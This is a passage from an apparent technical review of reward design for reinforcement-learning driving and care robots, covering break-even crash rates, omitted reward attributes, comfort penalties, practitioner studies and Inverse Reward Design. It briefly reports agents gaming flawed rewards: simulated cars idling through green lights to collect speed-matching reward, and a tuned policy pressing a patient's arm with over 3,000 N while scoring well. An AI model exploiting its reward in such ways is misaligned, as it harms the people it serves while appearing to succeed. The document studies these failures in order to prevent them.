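This is the indifference point, calculated the same way as the earlier estimate that the leg-sensing robot should stand still only if its chance of a collision exceeded 55%.

The reward function for turning at an intersection is simple enough to work through in full. The car loses 0.01 at each step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that the turn is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that time runs out after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The totals are

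$$G_{\text{success}} = 1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8,$$

$$G_{\text{crash}} = -10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1,$$

$$G_{\text{parked}} = -100 \times 0.01 = -1.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}} = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835.$$

The reward function therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one turn in six. For each crash at this rate, the car completes $0.835/0.165 \approx 5.06$ turns and half of another, so the distance per collision is

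$$(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02\ \text{km} = 0.11\ \text{km}.$$

The reward function for driving through a crowd scores driving and staying parked equally at one collision per 1.02 km. (The published calculation gives the crash total as −515.71, but its formula yields −2,342, which matches the table and fits the published result.) The other seven reward functions have no break-even point, because they score driving higher than staying parked even when a crash halfway is certain.

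For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. They included a rough figure for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, calculated by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would still be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

The comparison makes the reward functions look somewhat worse than they are, because intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than open road and people don't report every scrape to the police. But neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000, and few people would ride in a car that crashed on one turn in six.

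Further calculations, not in the audit, show how far the weights are from human standards. A factor of 2,000 puts the drunk teenagers at about 2,000 km per collision. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000, instead of 10, to break even at that rate. It would need a penalty of nearly 7 million to match sober teenagers.

The break-even point also depends on the time limit, which has nothing to do with safety. When parked vehicles or buildings block the car's view, the same intersection task allows 60 seconds, so a car that never moves loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful turn still takes 4 seconds, driving scores higher than never moving as long as the car crashes on fewer than 35% of its turns, which is twice the break-even rate when the view is clear.

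A car already waiting at the intersection faces a different trade-off, between delay and risk. A crash scores 10.9 points less than a success, so reducing the chance of a crash by one percentage point is worth 0.109 points, which equals the penalty for about 11 steps, or 2.2 seconds. The trained car should therefore wait an extra two seconds to avoid a 1% chance of a crash, but not three, while most drivers would wait much longer.

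Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. A car crashes constantly early in training, and with a penalty of 180,000 it may learn never to move, like the cup robot that never delivers. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty from a small value to its true one as the car improves, or starting the car with a reasonably good policy. Either would separate what helps training from what people consider an acceptable risk, though the audit doesn't test them.

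Expressing every outcome in dollars would also make the risk easier to judge. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. At that value, if a trip is worth $20 more to a passenger than staying at home and death is the only risk, driving breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips.

### What happens to things the reward leaves out

A reward function with perfect collision weights can still omit other important attributes. Knox and colleagues list some that a driving reward might need, including travel time, fuel, wear on the car, obeying the law, passenger experience, and effects on people outside the car. Some are hard to define. A driver who brakes late may frighten a passenger even though the car was never in danger, and a satisfaction survey after every trip would be a nuisance. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers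 choose the service again might be better evidence of their experience.

Even progress is hard to reward correctly. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, though the team would much rather have the second car for their own commutes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about how much harm such omissions can do. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, scaled so that a person always wants more of each. The person's true satisfaction is $U(s)$. Resources are limited by the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$. The robot maximizes a substitute reward that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the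 rest.

The theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as some level $u$:

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}.$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Then for any $u$, however low, any such substitute reward and any omitted attribute, there is a floor low enough that full optimization brings the person's satisfaction down to $u$ or below. If the set isn't compact for some $u$, this guarantee fails. All the functions must be continuous. The theorem covers every substitute reward of this kind, so no choice of weights on the included terms avoids the problem.

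In an invented example that meets the conditions, a car trades off progress $x$ against comfort $y$, with $x + y \le 0$, where zero is just a reference level on each scale. The passenger's satisfaction is $U = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$, but the reward counts only progress.

| Progress $x$ | Comfort $y$ | Satisfaction $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −16.1 |
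| 8 | −8 | −256 |

If a ride is slow and very smooth, more progress at first makes the passenger happier. After the second row of the table, further progress makes the passenger less happy, while the reward keeps rising. The final outcome for the passenger depends on the lowest value comfort can take. If that value is −2, the passenger ends up no worse off than at the start.

Real cars and care robots meet these conditions only in part. Comfort and travel time compete once a car is driving efficiently, because a faster trip needs harder acceleration and sharper turns. But the model assumes that giving up any attribute frees resources for another. A feeding robot can't get food to someone's mouth sooner by making its warning beep more unpleasant, so it has no incentive to do so.

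The assumption that training fully optimizes the reward is also too strong. Training for Assistive Gym's arm-lifting robots, for example, stopped far from the best possible policy. The assumption becomes more realistic as training algorithms improve, so an omission from the reward that did little harm with a weak algorithm can do more with a strong one.

The floor, meaning the worst an outcome can get, probably matters most in practice. Tyres and engines limit how rough a ride can get, so a car that ignores comfort may make passengers sick, but there is a limit to their discomfort. The floor for injury is much lower. For a care robot, weak motors or a limit on force raise the floor, whether or not the reward function mentions force. The theorem is therefore a good reason to install such limits for harms the designer might have forgotten, but it can't be used to predict how bad a particular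 robot will be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute unchanged. If it can, and the designer values the included attributes correctly, a higher reward always means a more satisfied person. This is hard because the designer would have to protect things nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the reward to cover whatever the person currently cares about most. With some further assumptions, this guarantees improvement as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond.

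*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts between people, which also leave things out, and concludes that these gaps are a basic feature of the problem and not just the result of poor engineering. Human workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts with shared ideas about what is wrong, but a car trained with a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions has no such ideas.

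### Measuring a comfortable ride

Driving rewards often omit ride comfort. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers they reviewed had no comfort term.

The others mostly penalize strong acceleration, large steering angles, steering back and forth, or jerk, which is how fast acceleration changes (in metres per second cubed, or m/s³). A car that takes one second to reach a braking rate of 3 m/s² has a jerk of 3 m/s³. If it takes a tenth of a second, the jerk is 30 m/s³, and the passengers' heads snap forward.

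Two of the papers penalize hard braking. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that this can conflict with safety. A car should brake as hard as it can if a child runs into the road. With a weighted sum, it does so only if the collision penalty, multiplied by how much braking reduces the risk of a collision, exceeds the penalty for braking. One of the reviewed papers avoids this trade-off by ranking its goals strictly, with comfort below safety and traffic rules. The designers then have to choose a threshold for each goal, and no two goals can be equally important.

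Abouelazm and colleagues found no comfort standard that suits a reward function for driving. The usual industrial standard concerns vibration in the spine and depends on the length of exposure and the passenger's age and height, but a driverless taxi may change passengers every ten minutes.

### A car with adjustable comfort

If passengers want different things from a car, each of them could set the weights. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car in CARLA with a separate reward for each of four driving styles, which were comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness. A passenger would give each style a weight between 0 and 1. The policy takes these weights as input, and they changed at random from run to run during training. A single policy therefore learned to drive with any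 mixture, and a passenger could change the style without retraining. A fifth reward, for basic driving skills such as staying on the road and avoiding collisions, is not adjustable.

Over 480 simulated runs covering all four styles, a higher comfort weight significantly lowered both speed and jerk (p < 0.001). In one right turn, the car set entirely to comfort averaged about 2 m/s with a sideways acceleration of only 0.9 m/s², while sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² when the car was set entirely to aggressiveness. However, the car completed only 57% of its routes on average. No passengers rated the ride, so the link between these measurements and comfort is an assumption.

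The comfort reward at each step is

$$r_{\text{comfort}} = 1.2 - 0.1|\Delta\theta| - 0.05|\Delta u| - 0.3|\Delta v| - 0.3|\Delta a| - 0.03\,\lVert \text{jerk} \rVert,$$

where the $\Delta$ terms are changes in steering, throttle, speed and forward acceleration since the last step. The following calculations are not from the paper. They assume that the software finds jerk by dividing the change in acceleration by the step length of 0.1 seconds.

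On a straight road, the last two terms are then identical. If acceleration changes by 1 m/s² in one step, the jerk is 10 m/s³ and each term subtracts 0.3. Check 6 is meant for finding this kind of redundancy.

The formula also doesn't penalize suddenness. If the car spreads that change of 1 m/s² over ten steps, each term subtracts 0.03 ten times, for the same total of 0.6. Hard braking incurs a larger penalty than gentle braking because the acceleration changes more as braking starts and ends, but a jolt incurs no more than a smooth build-up to the same braking. Squaring would help here, as it would with Assistive Gym's speed penalty, because a squared jerk penalty would be ten times as large for the jolt as for the ten-step change.

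The constant 1.2 also gives the car a reason to take longer when a passenger asks for comfort, because the car gets the full comfort reward whether it is parked or cruising steadily. Over 100 metres, the constant adds up to 600 points at 2 m/s and 300 at 4 m/s. This may partly explain why the comfortable car was slow, although smooth driving would slow it down somewhat anyway.

The fixed reward discourages parking by subtracting 3.5 points for each step of needless idling. If that penalty applies from the start, a car that never moves loses 700 points over a 200-step run, plus 5 when the run ends. A car that lightly hits an object in the first second loses about 14. The crash scores higher even with the comfort weight at its maximum, which gives the parked car back 240 points, so this 2025 design fails the simplest comparison in the 2021 audit.

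### Multiplying progress by comfort

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, took a different approach. Their car earns reward only for the percentage of the route it completes, and comfort and most traffic rules reduce that reward by multiplication:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 if the car obeys a rule and smaller if it doesn't. For example, the speeding factor falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. $T$ is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, either of which ends the run, and 0 otherwise.

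The comfort factor depends on six fixed limits. If the car exceeds $n$ of them, the factor is $1 - 0.5n/6$, so one violation cuts the reward by 8.3% and all six cut it by half. The team trained one car in CARLA and another in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recordings of real traffic. The table covers three of the six limits, with braking and speeding up as the two ends of a single limit on forward acceleration.

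| Quantity | CARLA limit | nuPlan limit |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 20 m/s² | 4.05 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 10 m/s² | 2.40 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 9 m/s² | 4.89 m/s² |
| Forward or backward jerk | 30 m/s³ | 4.13 m/s³ |

The CARLA limits are very loose. They allow braking at 20 m/s², which is about twice the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres can barely achieve half of that. Jaeger and colleagues chose wide limits so that the car could meet them, and they acknowledge that the result might be uncomfortable in a real car. The nuPlan limits are more believable because they come from recorded human driving, but those recordings don't show whether passengers liked the ride.

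Multiplying changes how a strict penalty affects a car that is still learning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a complete trip is worth 100 points and the car still drives roughly.

| Penalty | Rough trip, adding | Rough trip, multiplying | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 0 |
| Strong | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 0 |
| Very strong | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 0 |

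When a comfort penalty is added to the reward as a separate term, a strong enough penalty makes staying parked the best choice. Multiplying the reward by a comfort factor avoids this, because a rough trip still scores higher than no trip as long as the factor is above zero. The designer can therefore be strict about comfort without stopping the car from learning to drive. A parked car also earns nothing for being comfortable, as it would with a constant bonus. A factor is easier to interpret than a weight, because 8.3% of the reward means the same whether a trip is worth 1 point or 1,000.

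A multiplied penalty takes a share of the progress made in the same step, so a car that brakes violently to a standstill would lose almost nothing. The comfort penalty therefore stays in force for the next 500 steps (50 seconds) in CARLA, and until the end of the 15-second run in nuPlan. In nuPlan, exceeding the same limit again appears to add no further penalty.

Each penalty also reduces the effect of the others. Exceeding all six comfort limits normally halves the reward, a loss of 50 points on a 100-point trip. If the car is already losing half its reward for being about to hit something, the same discomfort takes away only 25 points. That seems right during an emergency stop, when comfort should matter less, but it also means that a car that tailgates is penalized less for a rough ride.

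One jolt early in the trip loses the car roughly 1.9 points. At its average speed of 16.4 km/h, the trained car covers about 228 metres in 50 seconds. That distance earns 22.8 points on a 1 km training route, and the jolt removes 8.3% of them. A crash halfway loses the remaining 50 points and 1 more. A crash ten metres from the destination loses only 2 points, about as much as one early jolt.

This design also fails the audit's comparison in CARLA, because crashing halfway earns 49 points and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that the car wouldn't learn to avoid driving early in training. In nuPlan they added a bonus for every step without a crash, because the car otherwise had nothing left to gain once it completed its short route. The bonus also happens to correct the order, since staying still earns 60 points and crashing halfway about 50. But a successful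 run earns 100, so driving still has the higher expected reward unless the car crashes on nearly 80% of its runs.

Even so, the trained car was much safer than earlier ones. In CARLA, it hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, a well-known driving agent trained with a sum of several rewards. A lenient reward function doesn't necessarily produce a reckless car, because a car that can drive well forfeits a lot of future reward if it crashes. The danger is that a lenient reward function will still train a car to drive even if it can't do so safely.

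Roach's reward also had a loophole. The car earned reward for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Since CARLA's lights stay red for a long time, some cars learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect reward at the next red. The multiplied reward removes this incentive because a car can earn at most 100 points on a route, however long it takes.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards using a driving score out of 100, which combines progress with penalties for mistakes. When each policy update used 256 samples of experience, Roach's reward scored 34 and theirs scored 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's fell to 2 and theirs rose to 38. Their final car scored 64, but it had 30 times as much training data, so the reward function explains only part of the improvement. The new reward seems to have helped mainly by making larger-scale training possible.

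For nuPlan, the team also trained a version that added comfort, speed and safety terms to progress, in the proportions that the benchmark uses for scoring. It scored 97 out of 100 for comfort, compared with 89 for the multiplied version, but it trained on twice as much data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In early CARLA experiments, a reward of this kind made driving worse because the car got stuck standing still, which earned it points for comfort and safety. Cars in nuPlan can't avoid driving because they start each run already moving at the speed of the recorded human driver.

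## Engineers setting reward weights by hand: what studies of them found

All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function the same way. They then ran an experiment to test how well people design reward functions by trial and error.

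### Thirty practitioners and a hungry agent

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent for a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry.

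Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They knew the goal exactly and could have expressed it with a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, yet 97% of participants wrote a more complicated reward function. The table shows one example.

| State of the agent | Simple correct reward | One participant's reward |
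|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant gave the worst state the lowest reward and the best state the highest, but an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking still collects up to 0.5 per step without ever eating. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, an agent that walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back averages about 0.62 per step when food and water are 3 steps apart, and about 0.39 when they are 9 steps apart. (This ignores discounting and assumes that the agent turns back if it becomes thirsty on the way.) The reward function therefore works at 3 steps, but at 9 steps the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

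Booth and colleagues found the best policy for each participant's final reward function by direct calculation, so a poor training run could not affect the result. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) ranked the wrong behaviour highest in at least one layout.

Most participants seem to have made the same mistake of scoring each state in isolation. While thinking aloud, 83% described judging how good a state was and giving it a matching number, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. A designer of comfort penalties can easily do the same by deciding that 20 N on the arm is "worth −1" without asking how many steps the contact lasts or what other rewards the robot receives in the meantime.

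### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

The second problem was overfitting, which here means choosing a reward function that works with one learning algorithm but not with others. Booth and colleagues took the reward functions of 22 participants who had tried several and whose final choice was correct in at least the easy layouts, and trained new agents on each function with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants (68%), a discarded reward function did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm. In one case, agents trained with the discarded function avoided hunger for about 28 steps per game on average during training, compared with 0.2 steps for agents trained with the final one.

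The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53%. A difference of four steps per game was enough to count as overfitting, and the researchers didn't check whether the final reward function was better with the participant's own algorithm. Participants also had a reason to overfit, because the designers of the ten best agents won a $10 bonus and the researchers trained each agent with the algorithm and settings its designer had submitted.

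The team's computer experiments give stronger evidence that the problem is real. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions for this game and ranked the results, then repeated the process with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on a set of 107 reward functions, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. An engineer who copies weights from a paper but uses a different algorithm may therefore get a robot that behaves very differently. Vaglio and colleagues found such differences when they trained their leg-sensing robot with three algorithms.

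Hungry-Thirsty is much simpler than a care task. Its designer sets four numbers and can check them against an agreed score. A designer weighing force against speed has no such score for comfort, so errors like these would be harder to notice.

### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

Trial and error is slow because the engineer has to train a robot to find out what each set of weights does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no new training for each set of weights. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and it works as follows:

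1. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of recorded runs and picks the better run in each pair.
2. Software calculates each run's total reward under the proposed weights.
3. For each pair, it checks whether the run with the higher total is the one the person picked.
4. It combines the results into a number from −1 (every pair disagrees) to 1 (every pair agrees).

The formula is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

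$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgement.

For example, suppose the person in the chair likes the cup-carrying robot's gentle run best, then its fast run, then no delivery. That ranking gives three pairs of outcomes to check at each force weight.

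| Force weight | Fast run | Gentle run | No delivery | Agree | Disagree | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | −20 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 8 | −20 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | −20 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −44 | −5 | −20 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 12 | −128 | −26 | −20 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |

The engineer can see that 1 is a better weight than 0.5 or 12. But the coefficient is the same at 0.5, where the robot shoves, as at 5, where it is gentle. At 5, the rankings differ only in the order of the two worse runs, which hardly matters if the robot learns to avoid both. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it can be high despite one serious error. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, the reward function scores a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a car that stays parked. The coefficient is still 0.67 because the rankings agree on the other five pairs.

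The coefficient does not change when the reward changes in ways that don't matter, such as when the whole reward is multiplied by 10. Adding a shaping bonus of the safe kind that Ng and colleagues described also leaves it unchanged, as long as the runs being compared start from the same conditions.

### Two studies with eleven practitioners each

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners helped an imaginary expert choose reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They saw the expert's ranking of 12 runs, and in each round they picked one of two reward functions. With no other information, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and was 95% when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. They also found the task less demanding, rating the workload at about 1.9 out of 7 instead of 3.2.

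These conditions were unusually favourable. Muslimani and colleagues generated the expert's ranking from the game's score, so it contained no mistakes or changes of mind. They also used that score to decide which reward function was better. This shows that practitioners can use the number well when the ranking behind it is right.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners tuned all eight weights of the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. This time one of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and participants watched 15 of the pairs. Everyone could see the total reward of each run as they changed the weights, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

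The team then trained landers with each person's final weights. The landers touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). These averages are misleading because the groups were so small. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, the largest possible for five success rates with that average. One person's weights must therefore have worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have been about 40%.

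Even so, four failures out of five is a poor result for professionals with advanced degrees who were given a reward function with its eight terms already written. The coefficient also saved little work, since people changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that software should fit the weights directly to the expert's choices.

Neither study involved a robot touching anyone. For a care robot, the person ranking the runs would need to feel the robot's touch or at least see the forces.

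### Handing the tuning to a language model

Many researchers now have a large language model do the trial and error. The model writes a reward function as code, the software trains a robot with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on the same simulated tasks with the same amount of training.

Reward functions written in the first round can perform very differently. In one example, a model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button, and the resulting robots succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. According to the paper, this is probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and after the first round the model mostly adjusted the weights instead of changing what the terms measured.

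The paper also tested 30 ideas for improving the process, some from earlier work and some new. Only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the model a summary of the training results or showing it its last four attempts. Even researchers' intuitions about how to tune a reward function seem to be unreliable.

High scores often came with strange behaviour. In Assistax, one of the test environments, a policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the task score, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 N, 20 times the industrial limit for the upper arm. This may have been one of the simulator's brief force spikes. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's preference reward, but the model had been improving the task score, which didn't include that reward.

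Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the official scores on a set of simple tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on Assistax. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that the correlation was lower on Assistax because viewers can't see contact force. A language model that judges videos would probably have the same difficulty.

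### When the exact weight matters

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* found that a wide range of weights worked, which is surprising if weights are so hard to choose. The researchers trained more than 500 policies, mostly for a simulated human arm. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The reward function for this task had a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for distance from it and an optional penalty for effort.

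In the arm study, when the reward had no effort penalty, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100%, although training took longer with the larger weights. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success, but the effort weight had a larger effect. With the other weights fixed, success tended to fall once the effort weight reached about 2, and above 10 most versions of the penalty stopped the arm from doing the task at all.

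Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) report a similar failure in *Trajectory First*, with a robot arm that had to press a button. When they greatly increased the penalty for collisions, robots trained with a standard method stayed away from the button altogether. The researchers then tried another method, which first searches for complete movements that score well and starts training from those. With the same penalty, every robot trained this way pressed the button, and the total rewards were much higher. Pressing the button was therefore still the better choice under that reward function, but the first robots had never learned to do it well enough to earn the higher reward.

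Most of the difference between these results comes from whether the reward terms conflict. The robot does best on both the bonus and the distance penalty by putting a finger on the right button, so changing their weights mainly affects how quickly the arm learns. It minimises effort and collision penalties by staying still, and a large enough penalty of either kind outweighs everything the robot can gain from the task.

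The cup robot shows how the usable range can shrink during training. For a fully trained robot, the gentle run scores highest at any force weight between 0.67 and 10, which is a wide range. Now suppose that early in training the robot always pushes with 12 N and manages to deliver the cup in only one run out of four, after 4 seconds. In the other three it runs out of time. At a force weight of $w$, trying earns on average

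$$0.25(16 - 12w) + 0.75(-20 - 12w) = -11 - 12w,$$

and staying still earns −20. Trying is better only if $w$ is below 0.75. A weight of 2 would be fine for a skilled robot but would teach this beginner to give up. Only weights between 0.67 and 0.75 suit both.

A wide range of weights should therefore work when the reward terms favour the same behaviour, or when training starts from reasonably good behaviour. The range will probably be narrow when a penalty discourages contact that the task requires and training starts from poor behaviour. Care robots usually fall into the second case, since feeding, washing and dressing all require some force on the person.

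Success rates can also make a reward function look less sensitive to its weights than it is. The arm study measured whether the arm pressed the button and how long it took. In a feeding robot, a different force weight could change how hard the robot presses without affecting either measure.

### Treating hand-set weights as evidence

Another approach is to assume that designers will get some weights wrong and work out what the robot should infer from them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that an engineer chooses a reward function with certain situations in mind, so the function is good evidence of what the engineer wants in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

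"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava because her test area has none. A robot that optimizes her reward function exactly as written may later drive through lava. A robot given a description of her test area could infer that a penalty for lava would have made no difference there, so its absence doesn't mean that she considers lava safe. Similarly, an engineer who tunes a washing robot only on healthy skin has given it no information about how to treat a wound.

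To turn this into mathematics, the team assumes that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If the designer's true weights are $w^*$, the probability of choosing the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G^*(\tilde w)\big),$$

where $G^*(\tilde w)$ is the average total that a robot trained on $\tilde w$ would earn in the training environment, as measured by the true weights. The number $\beta$ represents how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the ones the designer wrote down. If two sets would have led to the same judgements in the training environment, the designer's choice can't tell them apart.

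The robot also needs a cautious way to use these probabilities. As an invented example, suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, and crossing one square of lava would save 4 points' worth of walking. The average weight is 0, so a robot that planned for the average would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst of the likely weights instead. With a weight of −10, crossing would lose 10 points to save 4, so the robot goes around the lava.

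"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward function literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and had to work from 50 noisy measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward function depended on software that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the software sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the others because they had to infer the true weights from behaviour planned on the labels instead of the raw measurements.

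The researchers chose the flawed reward functions themselves, so no human designer took part. The method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things people would want. A dressing robot that refused to handle any garment it hadn't seen before would be safe but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer in such cases.

Booth and colleagues see the results of the Hungry-Thirsty experiment as support for the method's assumptions about designers, because many participants wrote reward functions that were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But five of the 30 participants wrote functions that were wrong even in the easy layouts. The 2017 model also treats a designer's errors as random, whereas most participants made the same kind of error by scoring each state separately. A robot could probably infer more from a designer's numbers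 if its model of the designer included this habit.

### One room at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same mathematics to make the designer's job easier. Engineers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer choose separate weights for each room. Their software treats each set as evidence about the true weights and multiplies the probabilities together:

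$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*).$$

As a simplified example, suppose one room contains a person and a vase, and the robot moves correctly there only if the weight for closeness to the person is more than twice the weight for the vase. A second room contains the vase and a table, and there the vase's weight must be more than three times the table's. The person's weight should therefore be more than six times the table's, although the designer never had to balance all three.

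The team tested this with people recruited online. In the first study, 30 people set weights for a robot moving around a grid. In the second, 60 people used sliders to set four weights for a simulated robot arm in a home, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Each participant used both methods. Averaged over the two studies, working on one environment at a time took 51% less time than the other method. In new environments, the resulting robots' shortfall from the best possible reward was also 70% smaller.

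In follow-up studies on the grid, the method had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, choosing weights was easy with either method, and with all five, the designer had to balance them all at once, as in the usual method. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. These results suggest tuning a care robot's weights on situations that each involve a few of the penalties, such as spills and speed in one and force and speed in another.

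Ratner and colleagues showed participants, who weren't engineers, the path the robot should take and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. The participants therefore didn't have to decide what good behaviour was. Someone setting comfort weights would first have to find out how close the arm may pass to a person's head, which can't be worked out from this mathematics.

Later work has extended both ideas. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward function to differ in kind from the designer's options, so a designer could work with a few simple terms even if what people want is more complicated. Booth and colleagues also describe a 2021 method by He and Dragan that searches for environments in which the current reward function leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. In Hungry-Thirsty, this method might have shown participants the layout with food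 and water in opposite corners before they submitted their final numbers.

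## Fitting rewards to people's comparisons of robot behaviour

To set a force weight by hand, someone has to decide how many seconds of delay to accept for each newton of force avoided. Most people find it easier to watch two runs of the robot and say which they prefer. With enough of these choices, called comparison data, software can estimate the weights or learn the whole reward function.

### From choices to a force weight

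Most methods of this kind use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher total reward, but sometimes pick the other one, especially when the totals are close. If $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the totals of two runs, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

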